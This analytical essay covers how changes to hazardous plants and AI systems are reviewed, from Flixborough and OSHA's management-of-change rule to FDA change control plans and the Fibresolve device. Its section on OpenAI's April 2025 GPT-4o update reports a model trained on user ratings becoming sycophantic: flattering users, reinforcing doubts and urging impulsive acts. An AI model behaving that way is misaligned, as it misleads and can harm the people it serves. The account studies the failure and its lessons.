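Several experts argued that a smaller pipe nearby had failed first, leading to a minor explosion that caused the bypass to fail. The inquiry rejected this because it required a long chain of unlikely events, whereas the simpler explanation required only one. Under either theory, the bypass was already close to its limit.

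In most of the earlier cases, the system moved toward a fixed safety boundary. At Flixborough the operators ran the plant much as before, but the bypass had lowered the boundary from somewhere above 11 to little more than 9. This change took only a few days and resulted from a decision that several people discussed in a meeting. A mandatory review could have caught this kind of change.

Staff had poured cooling water on small leaks of cyclohexane to dilute them, and nitrates in the water gradually caused the crack in the steel. Pouring water on a leak also changed the plant's conditions, but staff would probably have been much less likely to fill in a form for it.

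### What the American rule requires

The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant. OSHA (1992), the US workplace safety regulator, cited Flixborough as a reason for including management of change in its rule for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals.

The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has the current text of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, 29 CFR 1910.119. Paragraph (l) requires employers to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a hazardous process. The employer must address the first five points in the table before making the change and provide training before the process restarts.

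| Requirement | What it could have meant at Flixborough |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Calculating the forces on a bent pipe with bellows |
| Effect on safety and health | Working out how much cyclohexane would escape if the pipe broke |
| Changed operating procedures | Setting a lower pressure limit for restarts |
| Time period | Fixing a date for removing the bypass |
| Authorisation | Getting approval from a qualified mechanical engineer |
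| Training | Warning operators that a once harmless pressure was now dangerous |
| Updated documents | Recording the new pipe and its safe limits |

The rule lets employers decide who can authorise a change. Senior managers approved the Flixborough bypass, and the same people could have signed a form without noticing what was wrong. The requirement for a technical basis would probably have helped more, because somebody would have had to produce a calculation, and nobody had done one.

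### Replacement in kind

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The oil company Exxon proposed this wording and pointed out that the new part need not be the same brand and model. Staff can therefore replace a worn-out pump with another maker's pump without a review, if the new pump meets the specification. Without some exemption, reviewers would spend much of their time on routine repairs.

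How well the exemption works depends on how complete the specification is. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* gives replacing a steel valve with a brass one as an example of a subtle change that needs evaluation. If the specification gave only the valve's size and pressure rating, a mechanic might reasonably think that a brass valve satisfied it.

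An exact replacement can also preserve an old hazard, which a check for differences between the old and new equipment would not find. In 1997 the owner of a refinery in Texas City replaced a drum that released flammable material straight into the air. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management* describes the new drum as identical. The company's own standards recommended connecting it to a flare, which would have burned the material safely, but the owner did not do this. In 2005 the drum released the material that fuelled a major explosion.

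### Changes that escape review

Temporary changes also need a review. OSHA warns that they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody sets and monitors a time limit. A time limit also makes somebody responsible for restoring the original equipment. But an extension is easy to grant when the temporary arrangement has worked well, and that record may be no better evidence of safety than the two months that the Flixborough bypass ran without incident.

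OSHA requires reviews of only some organisational changes. In the enforcement memo *Management of Organizational Change*, Fairfax (2009) explains that a change in staffing or budget needs a review if it leads to a change in chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. For example, a cut in the maintenance budget needs a review if it makes inspections less frequent. The departure of Flixborough's works engineer might not have needed one, because the written procedures could have stayed the same while the people carrying them out became less able to spot a problem. After Texas City, the CSB recommended requiring reviews of organisational changes. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had already published a guide to such reviews, *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change* (1998).

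Staff may also make a change without realising it. CSB's *Management of Change* describes a 1998 fire at the Equilon refinery in Washington State. A storm cut the power while a large drum was filling with hot, tarry oil. About a day and a half later, the supervisor and operators wanted to empty it. Sensors on the outside read 230°F, against about 800°F for a typical full drum, so the crew thought it was safe to open. But only the material near the walls had cooled. Hot vapour poured out and caught fire, killing six people. A heat calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool. After a similar problem in 1996, an internal team had recommended written instructions for partly filled drums, but nobody finished them.

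In the same year, a detergent-ingredient plant in Baltimore had an explosion after a series of changes. The plant had switched to a different form of catalyst, which settled as sludge and blocked a reactor. A chemist and an engineer recommended adding water to dissolve the sludge. A supervisor then suggested a short burst of steam, but the night shift's instructions did not specify how long to apply it. The workers applied it continuously and the reactor exploded, injuring four people. Each step was meant to solve the problem left by the one before. The CSB thought a more structured analysis could have prevented both accidents, and advised companies to define safe limits so that staff would know when to call for a review.

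Approved limits do not solve the problem of small changes, because OSHA's guidance lets operators adjust a process without review as long as they stay inside them. Even reviewed changes can add up. Suppose a relief valve can release 100 kilograms of gas a minute and the worst emergency would need 80. Two teams each propose a different change that adds 15. If both start from the original figure of 80, each calculates a total of 95 and approves its change, but together the changes require 110. The rule's requirement to update documents lets reviewers see the combined effect of earlier changes. If the first team updates them before the second starts, the second will calculate 110 and see the problem.

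The rule gives some protection against unrecorded changes. Employers must certify every year that their operating procedures are current, and a team must update the hazard analysis at least every five years to match the present plant. A gradual change could still become large in five years. The team might also accept the present plant as its starting point without asking how much margin the original design had.

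### How well does it work?

Most of the available figures come from accidents. In *Chemical Safety Board To Issue Two Safety Bulletins* (2000), the board concluded that ineffective management of change had probably contributed to three serious accidents. Primatech, a consultancy, summarises a study of 68 accidents that the board had investigated, only about 40 per cent of which occurred in processes covered by the OSHA rule. Problems with process changes were in the second group of contributing causes, behind problems with non-routine work, safeguards, siting and procedures.

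*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) classified 81 incidents reported to the board between 2020 and early 2025, which killed 14 people in total. The main factor was equipment condition in 22 incidents, human and organisational problems in 19, and operating procedures in 11. The other 15 categories, including management of change, together account for the remaining 29.

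These figures suggest that poor review of changes is one important cause of accidents among several. They are a poor measure of how many accidents reviews prevent, because a bad proposal that a reviewer rejects never causes an incident. The categories also overlap. Flixborough could count as a failure of design, staffing or management of change.

Audits could provide better evidence. OSHA already requires employers to check their compliance at least every three years. Auditors could choose 50 differences between a plant and its original drawings and count how many went through a review. If companies published the results, researchers could test whether plants that review more of their changes have fewer leaks.

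### A controller that changes itself

Management of change depends on somebody proposing a change so that others can stop it. A controller that updates its settings every minute makes about 526,000 updates a year, and nobody proposes any of them. Staff could not write a technical basis for each update, or train operators in behaviour that might be different by the next shift.

When a controller moves a valve, it changes a flow or pressure that operators can compare with a limit. An update to the controller may change only how the plant will respond to a later disturbance, leaving current flows and pressures the same. An engineer could still treat these updates as part of normal operation, since ordinary controllers move valves all day without a review and operators are free to adjust a process within its limits. This is reasonable for a controller with one or two settings whose effects engineers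 understand.

A company could avoid continuous updates by freezing the controller and installing new settings every few months. Each new version would give reviewers a definite change to assess, unless it counted as a replacement in kind. OSHA's guidance lists "computer program revisions" among the equipment changes that need review. If the controller is a neural network, however, its weights, the numbers it learned from data, may change while the program stays the same. The company could argue that the new weights are a replacement in kind because they satisfy the design specification, just as a new pump does.

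The argument is weak if the specification covers only ordinary performance. Two pumps with the same materials, dimensions and ratings will usually behave alike, but two sets of weights can perform equally well on a normal day and respond very differently to a disturbance such as a pump failure. The stable and unstable estimates in the two-parameter loop are an example. New weights should count as a change unless the specification also covers the response to disturbances and engineers have tested the new version against it. That may be practical for a controller with a few settings, but it is much harder for a large network, because no set of tests can cover every condition.

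If a controller has to keep learning, the company could review the learning process in advance, much as regulators now do for some AI products. Reviewers would approve the update rule, the range of settings the controller may reach and the measured values at which it should stop updating. The controller could then update itself until it reached one of those limits. After that, a person would have to approve any further change. The limits would need to include one on the safety margin, measured by regular disturbance tests.

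## Approving updates to models: medical devices and a withdrawn chatbot release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some future changes to a medical device when it reviews the device for sale. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the new device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

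Without a plan, manufacturers must submit a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) that 510(k), the FDA's usual route for AI devices, took a median of 151 days in 2024. At that speed, a company that retrained its model every month and applied each time would have about five versions waiting for a decision at once.

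### What a plan contains

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It keeps the three parts that the FDA's December 2024 edition describes in detail.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes, which the FDA prefers to be few, specific and testable. A manufacturer might retrain the model on new data to make it more accurate, extend it to images from another make of scanner, or adapt it to a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce. The device's intended use must stay the same.

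The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and it sets pass marks in advance. Developers must keep the test data separate from the training data and compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and cannot release that version.

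The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of making them all.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a bedside monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A version that passes can go into use without a new application. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to add that use, because the plan did not cover it. In another example, a manufacturer needs a new application because it made a planned change but judged the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

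The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates itself automatically. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on these updates, and asks how often they will happen and whether each hospital's copy will adapt separately. It does not say how wide the boundaries may be, since that depends on the device's risks and benefits. But according to *AEGIS*, AI devices on the market are generally locked, so the model stays fixed until the manufacturer installs a tested replacement.

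Manufacturers must follow an authorised plan, although the guidance itself is not binding. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

The 2024 edition suggests dozens of questions to consider when writing a plan, including some about biased data and changes in clinical practice. None asks whether the device's own alerts prevented outcomes that would otherwise have appeared in its new training data. Updating a hospital risk model according to its plan could therefore still create the retraining loop that makes high-risk patients look safe.

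### How many devices have one

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

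Other counts are higher. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 (16.7 per cent). The consultancy Innolitics counted 30 among 295 (10 per cent) in its *2025 Year in Review*. Together they found 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers probably used different lists or criteria. In all three counts, only a small minority of devices had plans.

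Public documents do not always show what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues checked them for the FDA's three parts and for how the manufacturer would notify users, and found all four for only 72 per cent of the plans.

### A worked case: Fibresolve

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions. Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors tell them apart. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1 instead.

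In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The team included Imvaria staff.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

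With version 2, the share of diseased patients identified rose by an estimated 3.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1). The improvement is small enough to be due to chance, but the plan required only that version 2 not be worse by 10 points or more, so it passed easily.

A 10-point margin is generous enough that, with similar uncertainty, a version nearly 5 points worse could also have passed. If each version were compared only with the one before it, three such updates could cut the share of diseased patients identified from 41 per cent to about 27.

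As a second safeguard against this, Fibresolve's plan requires every version to meet the original device's targets, which are to identify significantly more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and clear significantly more than 80 per cent of those without it. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a version would have to identify about 33 of the 83 patients with the disease and clear about 184 of the 217 without it. Version 1 identified 34, so the fixed target leaves almost no room for decline and protects patients much better than the 10-point margin does.

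Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test cannot show how well either version works with today's patients and scanners. If Imvaria uses these patients again for version 3, developers may also start to favour designs that happen to work well on this particular group. Engineers made this one change by hand, using the same training patients as before, so its success is weak evidence of how a device that keeps learning from its own use would perform.

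### Rules in Europe, China and aviation

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the law, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. Broadly, this is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned in advance and documented are exempt, even if the system keeps learning in use. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of these planned changes must be.

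These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI already apply, as does a duty to support AI literacy among staff. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

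European manufacturers of medical devices still follow the older rules, under which an update may count as a significant change and need a new assessment. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to those rules. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the idea but object that a plan covers only changes a manufacturer can anticipate. They think such a plan does little for systems designed to keep learning in open-ended ways.

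China does not allow medical devices to learn in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer that retrains a model on new data needs another review if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. A test on only a few patients will rarely find a significant difference, so a harmful change could count as minor under this rule. Fibresolve's plan instead puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so a test on too few patients would produce a wide confidence interval and the new version would fail.

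In aviation, EASA's proposal also rules out learning during operation and requires a controlled process for updates. The FAA wants separate safety methods for fixed and learning systems.

| Regulator or law | Learning in use | Updates without a new review |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Considered case by case | Changes in an authorised plan |
| EU AI Act, from 2027–28 | Possible within limits set in advance | Changes documented in the first assessment |
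| China's device regulator | Not allowed | Retraining that makes no significant difference to performance |
| EASA's proposal | Not allowed in certified environments | Depends on the controlled update process |

In daily use these systems may differ less than the table suggests, since manufacturers in the United States mostly sell locked models anyway.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI needed no regulator's approval to update GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, and sometimes fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. A week later, the company described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

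OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

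As a simplified example, suppose an honest reply scores 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 1.2. After any one change, the honest reply leads by 1.8 points, but after all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.6.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its automatic tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable figures, despite the testers' doubts.

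The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both the reward signal and the trial. The taxiing aircraft had a similar problem when its monitor relied on the same camera as its controller.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

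OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the figures looked good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

People approved this update, so it was not machine-driven drift in the strict sense. But the model learned to flatter its users from training on a new mix of rewards, and nobody had decided that it should. Similarly, nobody at the hospital with the retrained alarm decided to stop treating high-risk patients.

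### Which step would have caught it?

A list of the planned changes would probably not have helped much, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and each change would have looked sensible.

An impact assessment would have had a better chance of catching the problem, because it would have required someone to write down the risks of rewarding user approval. OpenAI had discussed one such risk, sycophancy, in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. An FDA-style plan would then have required the manufacturer to explain which test addressed that risk and what result would count as a pass. Such a test was the most important omission and the one most likely to have stopped the release.

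This is partly hindsight. A chatbot can go wrong in many ways, and a reviewer might have listed others and missed this one. OpenAI's explanation is also provisional, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time to see which mattered.

OpenAI had another chance to stop the update at final approval. Like the engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers had doubts but little data. OpenAI could have required someone to explain the testers' unease before release. This would cause little delay if testers rarely feel uneasy about a good model, but OpenAI does not report how often that happens.

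Monitoring after release caught the problem within about two days because so many people used the model and the flattery was easy to see. A small rise in missed diagnoses at a few hospitals could take months to notice. A gradual change in ChatGPT would also have been harder to catch. If each of several updates made the model only slightly more agreeable, users might prefer every version to the last, and no single release would stand out.

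### Freeze, approve each update or set bounds?

Freezing a model prevents its own updates from causing drift and lets engineers keep learning about one fixed version. But a frozen model can become less safe when the world around it changes.

About 28 per cent of Fibresolve's test patients had the disease, and 59 per cent of version 2's positive results were correct. If doctors began using it on a wider group in which only 10 per cent had the disease, only about 29 per cent of its positive results would be correct, even if it still identified the same share of diseased patients and cleared the same share of the others. Doctors who trusted a positive result as much as before would be wrong much more often.

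Freyer and colleagues argue that changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement gradually make static models less accurate. They do not measure this decline, but the sepsis alerts that a hospital switched off during COVID-19 are one example. Adam and colleagues' frozen model also did worse than an updated one when there was no feedback loop. Real cases of slow decline are hard to count because, as *AEGIS* explains, the FDA does not require anyone to report a gradual loss of accuracy.

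The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, 60 of which were associated with 182 recall events. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls probably reflect faults present from the start more often than slow changes in the world. They are a reason not to rely on a single approval, whether or not the model is later updated.

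Requiring approval for each update lets a reviewer refuse a bad one. Most of the evidence on this policy concerns its cost. Freyer and colleagues report that the expense of new assessments often leads manufacturers to sell static models, so a rule meant to control updates may prevent them. The GPT-4o release also shows that approval does not help much when reviewers lack the right test. However, OpenAI was reviewing its own product under commercial pressure, and an outside regulator might have been stricter.

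Case-by-case approval can also miss the cumulative effect of small changes. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Almarie and colleagues found that the earlier device had typically been on the market for only 2.2 years, and that few were used as the comparison for more than one new device. After five generations, or about 11 years, nobody may have compared the newest device directly with the first. This chain of comparisons resembles the moving baseline that can hide a shrinking safety margin, though the FDA also looks at each device's own test results.

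The law partly deals with this for devices that have a plan. A manufacturer that bases a new application on such a device must compare against the version from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA clears a changed version in a later application, that version can become the point of comparison. Changes too small to need an application are another gap, because manufacturers of most devices only have to record them.

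The third policy is to approve a limited range of updates in advance. A company has used such a plan to release a new version of Fibresolve, and the fixed targets show how a plan can limit cumulative decline. But there seems to be no published study of whether patients do better when manufacturers use these plans, and such a study would be difficult because so few plans are in use.

Freyer and colleagues correctly object that plans cover only changes somebody can anticipate. That limit is also a reason to favor the plans, since the changes nobody anticipated are the ones that most need a fresh review. The objection is stronger in an emergency. In a new pandemic, a hospital may need a changed model within days, when its plan does not cover the change and a normal review takes months. Switching the model off may then be the only safe choice.

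On this evidence, bounded updating looks best when engineers can measure the harm they worry about and the limits stay tied to the original approval. Freezing the model is safer when mistakes are slow to appear or nobody has a good test for them, as long as someone keeps checking it against current conditions. Large changes still need their own approval under either policy.

Manufacturers could collect better evidence by keeping the original version and running it silently on current patients, alongside the version in use. The FDA already asks them to compare new versions with the original, but a comparison on old records, like Fibresolve's, cannot show what has changed since those records were collected. If the original does as well as the current version on new patients, the updates have added risk for little benefit. If it does much worse, freezing it would have harmed patients. The comparison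 would have to account for patients whose outcomes changed because staff acted on the current version's alerts.
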